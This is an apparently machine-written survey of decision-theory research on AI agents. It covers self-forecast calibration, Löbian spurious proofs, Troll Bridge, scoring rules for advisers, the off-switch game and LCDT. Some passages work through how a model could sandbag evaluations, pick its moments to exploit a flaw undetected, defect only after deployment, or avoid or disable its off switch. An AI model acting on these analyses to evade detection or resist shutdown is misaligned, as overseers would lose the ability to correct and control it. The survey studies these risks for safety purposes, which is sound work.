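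### Who benefits from better self-forecasts

Overconfidence harms people who delegate work to agents. A user who hears that a patch has a 73% chance of being correct may skip a review that she would insist on at 35%. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that people should keep overseeing agents, especially when the stakes are high, and that the bug-hunting prompt does not replace that oversight.

But accurate self-forecasts could also help an agent do harm. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack, where a failed step can lead to detection. Another example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model wants to get 45 out of 100 questions right and expects to solve 90% of those it tries. It will try 50 and get the rest wrong on purpose. If it solves only 60% of those 50, it scores 30, which evaluators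 may find suspiciously low.

The two repairs can have opposite effects on such an agent. Take the earlier example in which honest reporting is worth 10 and exploiting a security flaw is worth 100 if the agent escapes detection and −100 if it doesn't. Exploiting is worthwhile to the agent only if its chance of escaping is above 55%. Suppose the agent has 100 opportunities and would escape detection in 40 of them:

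| Agent's forecasts of escaping | Attempts | Undetected | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for every opportunity | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 40% for every opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% for 30 opportunities, 19% for the other 70 | 30 | 27 | 3 |

Correcting only the level of this agent's forecasts stops it from exploiting, because it learns that exploiting isn't worth the risk. Also improving how its forecasts rank opportunities makes it much more dangerous. If overseers shut an agent down the first time they catch it, and opportunities keep coming at the same rates, the overconfident agent gets away with an average of 0.7 exploits before being caught, while the agent that picks its opportunities gets away with 9.

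Overconfidence is still not a good safeguard. The overconfident agent has a 40% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, which is unacceptable if a single success could cause irreversible harm. With other payoffs, correcting the level of the forecasts could also lead an overly pessimistic agent to act when it otherwise wouldn't.

Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits several risks from current models, but warn that calibration could improve quickly. They suggest measuring models' forecasts of their own success on tasks where they try to get harmful code past a monitor. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko raise a similar concern about agents that can track their own running time. Such agents are easier to control, but they could also use that ability against their overseers.

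Developers can give users better forecasts without changing the agent. A user with records of past results can correct for the agent's average over- or underconfidence herself, and a separate model like the one Zhang and colleagues built can better distinguish likely successes from likely failures. An agent that could see that model's scores might still use them to choose its opportunities to misbehave, so developers who don't trust the agent would have to hide them.

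## Reasoners whose forecast helps decide the action: the five-and-ten problem

A coding agent's forecast that its patch has a 73% chance of passing the tests doesn't affect the patch, and running the tests will show whether the patch works. But an agent that can study its own program may work out which action it will take before it acts. Its forecasts for the other actions then concern situations it knows won't arise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can go wrong even when the choice is easy. In its example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill.

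Most theories of choice treat the world as a function from the agent's action to a result. Demski and Garrabrant study agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent's choice is one more fact about that world, and the agent will actually take only one action.

### A proof that makes itself true

The agent in the example knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes 5, it gets *x*, and if the agent takes 10, it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, although one would expect it to find none.

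The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. For any sentence P, the system can express the claim "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove this claim, it can also prove P.

The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence S, "if there is a proof of S, then P". If S has a proof, then P has one too, because the system can verify the proof of S and then apply S. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if S has a proof, P is true. This is what S states, so the argument proves S, and P follows.

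In the agent's case, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent's search finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10. In logic, an if–then sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is also true.
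5. A proof of P would therefore make P true.
6. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
7. The agent finds that proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no mistake, and P is true, so the agent can't correct itself by thinking longer.

The result depends partly on the agent's program treating the two bills differently, since it takes the 5 if it finds a suitable proof and the 10 by default. Another agent might search for any proof about both payoffs, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one it finds. It would take the 10, because there is a very short proof that each bill pays its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and unlike proofs of the real payoffs, they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated enough world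 this agent would find a spurious proof first.

People have no trouble taking the 10. In the online discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of this part of the work, Demski suggests that a person who is sure of taking the 10 may still believe absurd things about taking the 5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. These beliefs do no harm because they concern the worse option.

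### What could make the forecast accurate

Rational expectations require an accurate forecast for every action, including those the agent never takes. The proof shows that a true if–then sentence about an action may not be an accurate forecast. Once the agent takes the 5, "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" and "if the agent takes the 10, it gets a million" are both true.

Conditional probability doesn't help either. The probability of getting 10 dollars given that the agent takes the 10 is the probability of both happening divided by the probability of taking the 10. If the agent is certain to take the 5, this is zero divided by zero.

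A little doubt makes the fraction well defined, but the resulting forecast can still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent will lose 100 through its other mistakes. The agent forecasts −90 for going right. This forecast is calibrated, since only damaged agents go right, but an undamaged agent that went right would get 10. As in the hospital records, the forecast doesn't separate an action's effects from the reasons for taking it. Here the forecast also helps ensure that only damaged agents go right, because it stops undamaged agents from doing so.

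An accurate forecast for taking the ten-dollar bill would be 10, the payoff if an intervention made the agent take it. A reader can find this answer by imagining a different program in the agent's place. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this already divides the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the problem. The agent can't observe how the world would respond to a different program. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to have great trouble with such choices, but they think the example shows that theorists don't yet understand how an agent should reason about actions it won't take.

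### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the agent choose at random with a small probability, so that it occasionally takes each action. If it faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, it will sometimes take the 10 and see what that pays. It also can't prove in advance that it won't take the 10, so the spurious argument fails at step 4.

A related remedy is the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its logic is consistent, it will never find such a proof.

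In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant stresses that the exploration has to be real. An agent that assigns a small probability to taking the 10 but never takes it has no justification for that probability. Real exploration is dangerous, however, when some actions, such as the agent shutting itself off, can't be undone. If an agent explores in 1% of its decisions and a tenth of its exploratory actions are irreversible, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one irreversible action within 1,000 decisions.

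Exploration can also mislead the agent. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only when it explores, on rare, random occasions, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may see no point in punishing it. The agent would then learn that stealing is profitable, even though it wouldn't get the job if it stole regularly.

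### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule can itself keep an agent from a good action. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes an example based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

The agent is certain of everything its logic proves. If it is certain that it won't cross, it crosses, and if it is certain that it will cross, it stays. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected value, and stays if the two are equal. The dumb reason is crossing because of the chicken rule. That could happen only if the agent's logic had wrongly proved that it wouldn't cross, so the bridge is safe if the logic is consistent. The agent nevertheless stays, for the following reason:

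1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Because of the proof, the agent values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It can't have crossed for the higher expected value, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
4. A proof that crossing yields −10 would thus make that claim true, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.
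5. The agent finds the proof and stays.

The agent never weighs the risk that its logic is inconsistent. If an explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001 instead of 10, it would still not cross, even though crossing would be worthwhile if its logic had just a one-in-a-million chance of being consistent.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross. Demski considers a learning agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. He reports, without giving the proof, that such an agent might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian argument and stops. It stops even though all its deliberate crossings went well, because it gives the proof more weight than that record.

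An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which doesn't reason about proofs, may or may not learn to cross, depending on its initial belief. If it expects crossing to go well, it crosses deliberately, earns 10 and keeps crossing. If it expects crossing to go badly, it crosses only when exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. Its pessimism then fits all its data, like the central bank's false belief. Demski considers this less troubling than the logical agent's failure, because the logical agent reaches the same conclusion whatever it believed at first.

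One reader objected that the logical agent's reasoning seems sane, because an agent that insists on proof would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski accepts that the reasoning isn't obviously wrong, but compares it to judging a move in chess. A player should look at the position the move leads to. If she instead reasons that only a mad player would make the move, and that her later moves would therefore be terrible, she may reject a good move that looks mad only because she avoids it.

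The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs but leaves agents vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Demski suggests that theorists may have to accept some vulnerability of this kind, and he doesn't consider the troll a major practical danger. Reasoning with probabilities avoids some other difficulties caused by Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies whether agents keep their properties over time. In that setting, Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, but not for agents that reason probabilistically.

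### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's belief that it will take the 5 is self-fulfilling, but a belief that it will take the 10 could be too. In *FixDT*, Demski describes fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), credited mainly to Garrabrant and Eisenstat, in which the agent chooses between such self-fulfilling beliefs.

Let *f*(*p*) be the probability that an event happens if the agent settles on the forecast *p*. The theory has two requirements:

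- **Epistemic constraint:** *f*(*p*) = *p*, so the forecast must be correct once its own effects are included.
- **Instrumental constraint:** among the forecasts that satisfy this condition, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a robot's arm takes the ten-dollar bill with exactly the probability *p* that the robot forecasts, and otherwise takes the five. Every forecast is then calibrated, and the expected payoff is 5 + 5*p* dollars. The robot should forecast 100%, which makes its arm take the ten. A forecast of 0% would also be calibrated, but the arm would then take the five.

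Some events have no correct forecast, such as an event that happens exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 50%. FixDT avoids this by requiring the agent's version of *f* to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. The agent therefore has to approximate the sudden drop at 50% with a steep slope.

The main difficulty is learning *f*, because the agent sees only what happens after the forecast it makes. Suppose that forecasts of 0% and 100% are both self-fulfilling and that 100% gives the better result. Under the false hypothesis that *f*(*p*) = *p*/2, only 0% is self-fulfilling. If the agent settles on 0%, the event never happens. This outcome is consistent with both the true *f* and the false hypothesis, so the false hypothesis is self-confirming.

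Some correct forecasts are also unstable. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts how many banks will suffer runs each week. The forecasts affect depositors, and the actual number is always about 5% higher than the forecast. A forecast of zero would be correct and best for everyone. But if the network forecasts 20 runs, 21 happen, and if it then forecasts 21, 22 happen. Each honest correction leads to more runs, and the weekly number doubles in about 14 weeks.

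The network could instead publish forecasts 10% below its honest ones. The number of runs would then fall by about 5.5% a week (0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945). But the published forecasts would be consistently too low, and viewers who noticed might add the 10% back.

Demski thinks agents can probably learn stable fixed points, which nearby forecasts move towards when the agent corrects its errors. A reviewer of the post saw nothing wrong with restricting the agent to these. The reviewer sketched an agent that watches two systems, one it can control through its forecasts and one that behaves like a fair coin. The agent can work out which one it controls from the history of both. Stable fixed points may be enough for controlling a motor, but as the news network example shows, the best forecast can be unstable.

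### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the question of what reward an untaken action would have produced by defining rewards only for the options the agent picks. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. Write *e*ₜ for the agent's estimate in decision *t*, *r*ₜ for its reward and *h*ₜ for a hypothesis's promise. The agent is rational, in the theory's sense, if it meets two conditions:

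- **No overestimation:** the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ does not stay above zero in the long run.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the options it recommends. At the times when the agent rejects the hypothesis, the sum of *r*ₜ − *h*ₜ over the tests so far must tend to minus infinity.

The no-overestimation condition rules out lasting overconfidence about the options the agent picks. An agent that always took the five-dollar bill and expected 5 dollars would meet this condition, so the coverage condition is needed to make the agent find something better.

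Dividing the payoffs by 10 to fit the scale makes the bills worth 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis always recommends the ten-dollar bill and forecasts a payoff of 1. This forecast is correct in every test, so the hypothesis's sum stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is always 1. To avoid overestimating, the agent has to earn 1 on average, so it takes the ten-dollar bill in all but a vanishing share of decisions. A hypothesis that recommends the five-dollar bill because the ten-dollar bill supposedly pays nothing can't prevent this, since it forecasts only 0.5.

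The theory also handles cases where rational expectations are impossible. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever option an agent picks without randomising, the other would have given more, so it can't forecast both rewards correctly and choose the better option. Under the theory, the agent learns to pick the safe option almost always and to expect a reward of 0.5.

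The agent's regret, by the usual definition, is 0.5 each time, although it could never have collected the extra money. An agent could keep its regret low by randomising if the environment couldn't predict its random numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this, because minimising regret can mean earning less.

The proof that such agents can exist constructs one that holds an auction among hypotheses before each decision. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, and no hypothesis can bid more than its wealth. A hypothesis that bids 1 and earns 0.5 loses 0.5 each time it wins, so it soon can't bid high enough to win again. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even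 a bankrupt one eventually gets another test. But the total allowance paid out per decision shrinks towards zero, so overestimates have less and less effect on the agent's average estimate.

These guarantees hold only in the long run and don't determine what the agent should do in any single decision. The agent also considers only the immediate reward, so it would ignore how a test that permanently damaged it would reduce its later rewards.

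The theory also allows many outcomes when such agents play against each other, and it doesn't determine which one they will reach. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of them can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. For example, they can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each would earn more by defecting whatever the other does.

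### Rewards that depend on the policy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. If the predictor predicts the choice correctly, the agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory learn to take only the closed box, because doing so reliably pays more.

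In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied a predictor that has access only to the agent's policy, the probability that it makes each choice. They call a task a Newcomblike decision process if its results can depend directly on the policy as well as on the action. For example, human drivers may cut off a self-driving car if they know that cars of its type are always careful. A trial in which each car drove carefully on random days wouldn't reveal this effect, because other drivers wouldn't know which days those were.

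In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking it alone, and the open box contains 5:

| Probability of taking only the closed box | Value of taking only the closed box | Value of taking both | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

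The best policy is to take only the closed box every time. But under every policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking just that one, and a learner that estimates the value of each action will learn this. It takes both boxes more and more often, and its average reward falls towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that policy. The result requires that the learner's value estimates become accurate and that it increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Here, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. The learner then correctly forecasts 5 for taking both and 0 for taking only the closed box. It has no regret as long as the policy stays fixed, but it earns half of what it could.

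Sometimes a learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and survives only if Death goes to the other one. Death knows the traveller's policy and chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores, never mixes the two evenly, so it can't settle.

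Other learners choose at random, favouring actions with higher estimates, and become less random over time. In simulations of a similar problem, they usually settled on the right mixture of actions if their randomness fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action task, the Repellor Problem, and proved that such a learner almost surely never settles on a policy in it. The only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of one third, and any small deviation from it tends to grow.

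Rock-paper-scissors probably has the same effect. The opponent copies the agent's probabilities, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock gives a draw every time, and no policy does better. But an agent that always plays rock will find, when it explores, that paper wins. It switches to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. In the simulations, the agents kept cycling and each cycle took longer than the last, but Bell and colleagues have not proved that the cycling continues forever.

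They suggest that a learner might avoid these problems by predicting the reward for a whole policy instead of for each action. This should work in principle, because the last column of the table is highest for the best policy, but they leave open how practical it would be.

### Advisers who influence the decision

A forecast can also affect results through another person's decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Among one type of patient, 90% die without extra care and 20% die with it. If the forecast is 90%, they get extra care and only 20% die, but if it is 20%, they don't get it and 90% die. The forecasts of a model repeatedly retrained on the results would swing back and forth across the threshold. A model that instead maximized its accuracy would forecast exactly 70%,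 which is just too low for extra care, so 90% would die.

The hospital could ask for two conditional forecasts, one for if it gives extra care and one for if it doesn't. But it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses, and the adviser can influence that choice. In Othman and Sandholm's 2010 study of this problem, a decision-maker wants a good result, which has a 50% chance under action A and 25% under action B. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For a single forecast that doesn't affect events, honesty maximises the expected score.

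If the adviser is honest about both actions, the decision-maker chooses A, and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If the adviser claims that A has only a 20% chance and is honest about B, the decision-maker chooses B. The false forecast for A is then never tested, and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.56 because results under B are easier to predict.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single adviser solves this problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that honest forecasts are possible if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random. Rewarding the adviser in proportion to the decision-maker's utility would also give it reason to recommend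 the best action, but the decision-maker would first have to specify that utility.

Hudson's solution is to have at least two advisers compete. Each adviser's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. An easily predicted action helps all the advisers equally, so none gains by steering the decision towards it. The decision-maker chooses the action with the most favourable forecast from any adviser.

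If the same example has two advisers and both are honest, each has an expected score of 0. If one claims that A has a 20% chance while the other truthfully says 50%, the decision-maker still chooses A, and the dishonest adviser loses 0.22 on average. If both say 20%, the decision-maker chooses B, but either adviser could then gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A, so the shared lie isn't stable. An adviser who claimed that B has a 60% chance would get B chosen but lose 0.25 to an honest rival.

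Hudson proves that the decision-maker picks the best action in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve that. The result assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Advisers with different information might honestly disagree, and Hudson leaves that case to future theoretical work.

Forecasts for actions the decision-maker doesn't choose can still be wrong. In the example, both advisers could say B has a 10% chance instead of 25%, with no effect on the decision or their scores. But they can't exaggerate without limit. If one said 1%, the other could claim 51% to get B chosen, and would win because its forecast would be less wrong. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose randomly among the acceptable actions, without risking a disastrous one.

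Hudson also trained small neural networks as advisers in a simulated task with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately accounted for how forecasts affected the decision. Networks trained with an ordinary accuracy score learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and utility both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned, most quickly when the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same network.

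## Two safety designs that depend on what the machine expects

Hudson's scoring rules give advisers a reason to forecast accurately. Two other proposals try to make a machine safe through the forecasts behind its own decisions. In the off-switch game, a robot lets people turn it off because it is unsure what they want, so the design works only if the robot is unsure enough. The other proposal, LCDT, has an agent choose on the false assumption that nothing it does can affect anyone else's decisions.

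### The value of letting a human decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the first design in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot wants to maximise a human's utility, but doesn't know the utility U that one particular action would have for her. It has three options:

- **Act** without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields U.
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
- **Defer**, by proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

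A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is at least zero. Deferring therefore yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is higher than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Acting is worth 1, and deferring is worth

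E[max(U, 0)] = Φ(1/σ) + σφ(1/σ),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. The last column below is for a human who makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes:

| σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from deferring instead of acting | Human error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
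| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 4 | 40% | 1.15 | 35% |

Asking a human usually takes time. Suppose the delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. A robot that believes σ is 0.5 acts alone, because it expects asking to gain only 0.004 before subtracting that loss. If the true σ is 2, it forgoes about 0.30 each time, after subtracting the loss. The robot's estimate of the action's average value is exactly right. That would be enough if it could only act or switch off, but the value of asking also depends on how widely U varies.

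The robot also loses out when it overestimates σ. If the true σ is 0.5 and the robot believes it is 2, it gives up 0.1 for advice worth 0.004. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a version of the game in which the robot gets a noisy signal of what the human wants, and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

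In this game, the human's response is the robot's only evidence about U, so a robot that always acts without asking her can't discover that it is overconfident. If developers made it ask about 50 actions, it would expect her to reject about one, but she would reject about 15. With other sources of evidence, the robot could correct its overconfidence without asking, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it might then disable its off switch, gather the evidence and decide for itself.

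### When the human makes mistakes

The robot also has to see the human's decision as evidence about U. If it thinks she presses the switch half the time, at random, deferring is worth only half as much as acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and find that the robot defers only if its uncertainty about U is large enough to outweigh her unreliability. A robot that is certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

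*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. The robot infers her preferences from the orders and may disobey one that looks like a mistake. The paper proves that the best such robot, if its model of her is correct, does at least as well as one that always obeys, and does better if she isn't perfectly rational.

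The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose three routes take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and a passenger orders the 30-minute one because it has the fewest bends. A car whose model includes only travel time can't account for this order, because someone who wanted a short trip would choose 20 minutes and someone who wanted a long one would choose 40. The car therefore treats the order as a mistake and overrides her.

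In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. An extra feature adds one more possible reason for a person's order, and with enough orders the robot can learn that the feature doesn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple.

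They also found advantages in a simpler method of inference, which picks the preferences that make the orders so far most likely. A robot using this method obeys the first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order best. A fully Bayesian robot may not, because its prior can outweigh the order. The robot using the simpler method also acts the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is.

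The robot can use this property to test whether its model is missing features. It obeys its first ten orders regardless, then works out what share of them it would have obeyed if each had been the first. If the share is well below 100%, its model is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary version when features were missing and equally well when none were.

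### Errors that uncertainty doesn't cover

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that uncertainty doesn't help a robot whose hypotheses are all wrong in the same way. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. A programming error reverses a sign in 10% of cases, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

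The faulty robot is still unsure which value is right, but it prefers the risky action either way, so no human order, not even one to shut down, can change its choice. The error coincides with the harmful case 5% of the time, which reduces the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else went perfectly, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

The game assumes that the robot assigns some probability to the truth, but an off switch is most needed when that assumption fails. Carey argues that designers can't anticipate everything that might matter, and that reasoning over all possible values would take far too much computation.

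The human can do better if developers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. She orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path anyway. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But a robot with the error will avoid the place where the switch works if it can, and the human will again lose 50.

Developers could reward the robot for shutting down. If the reward is too large, even a robot that works properly shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise expect to receive, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch has even a tiny drawback, but avoids the switch when doing so has even a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

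Carey also shows how Milli and colleagues' test can miss an error. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and treats them as one. It correctly predicts that the human will keep ordering this action, so it passes the test, and then it carries out the bad version. Carey recommends building a robot that has a small shutdown module, which developers can verify separately, and no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a robot is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

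### Further conditions for deferring

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines what the robot must assume about its own use of information. In one example, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But the assistant might mishear her answer. If it would mistake a yes for a no, or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, it should book without asking.

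The robot may also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that exact Bayesian updating is often computationally intractable, and that any chance of updating incorrectly can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations. Such a robot resembles Professor Procrastinate, who declines a task because he predicts he would handle it badly. Neth adds that a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may also avoid asking, since an answer can be misleading.

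Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and her assistant knows whether its code suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old code | New code |
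|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should allow the code only on the new system, where it is worth 2 on average, so the overall average is 1. Even though the human is perfectly rational, the pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

The problem would disappear if the assistant could tell the human everything it knew. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the assistant defer to her less. These results concern a single decision in which the assistant loses nothing by asking.

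Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the robot learn its uncertainty from data instead of assuming it at the start. For instance, it learns how much butter someone likes in risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes, some of which she can barely tell apart. They confirm that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about her utility. More data can therefore weaken its reason to defer, which is harmless only if its remaining uncertainty is accurate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds actions that let the robot block or cause its own shutdown, and requires that preferences about the task and about shutdown be independent of each other.

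*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that applies to agents without this kind of uncertainty about human wishes. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it predicts will happen if it keeps running will reliably prevent its shutdown, and one with the opposite preference will cause it. The theorem doesn't require the predictions to be right, so it also covers an agent that overestimates how much good it will do.

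### LCDT

The blog post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* starts from the problem that nobody can define deception precisely enough to forbid it. It proposes making the agent expect no benefit from influencing people. Like Xu and colleagues' floor on risk estimates, this design deliberately uses a false belief.

LCDT stands for "Lonely CDT". CDT is causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects. The agent has a diagram of what affects what, with labels showing which points are decisions by agents. LCDT changes the diagram before each choice:

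1. The agent finds every path of arrows from its own decision to another agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own.
2. It cuts the last arrow in each path, the one that leads into the other decision.
3. It replaces that decision with a fixed forecast, averaged over a prior for what the agent itself might do.
4. It picks the action with the highest expected utility in the altered diagram.

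The agent learns from an accurate diagram and makes the cuts only when choosing an action. It can therefore know that people respond to what it does, but this knowledge does not affect its decision.

One of the post's test problems rewards an agent for imitating people. Suppose there are ten rounds. In each of the first nine, the agent knows what the human will do and earns 1 for doing the same. A match in the last round earns 100. If the agent failed to match the human in all nine earlier rounds, the last human copies the agent. Otherwise, she picks one of two actions at random.

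An agent that imitates correctly earns 9 + 50 = 59 on average, while one that fails on purpose earns 100, so an agent using causal decision theory would fail on purpose. LCDT removes the causal arrows from the early rounds to the last human. An LCDT agent therefore forecasts the same chance of a final match whether it imitates correctly or fails on purpose, and it imitates correctly. Its regret is 41, as its designers intend.

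In another test, an agent can't tell whether it is in training or in use. If it defects in training, an overseer catches it and it earns 1. If it cooperates, it moves on to use, where there is no overseer, and defecting earns 4 while cooperating earns nothing. An agent that always defects earns 1, but one that defects with probability 5/8 at each stage earns about 1.56 on average, because it sometimes cooperates in training and then defects in use.

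LCDT removes the overseer's response from the agent's forecast. The agent expects no gain or loss from defecting in training and some gain from defecting after deployment, so it always defects. Its developers can see the fault during training and correct it. LCDT is meant to stop an agent from hiding bad aims, but it doesn't give the agent good ones.

### What the agent would overlook

The false forecast also rules out useful influence. An LCDT agent wouldn't ask someone to open a door, because it would expect the request to change nothing. If its reward depended on a person's approval of its answer, it would be indifferent between right and wrong answers.

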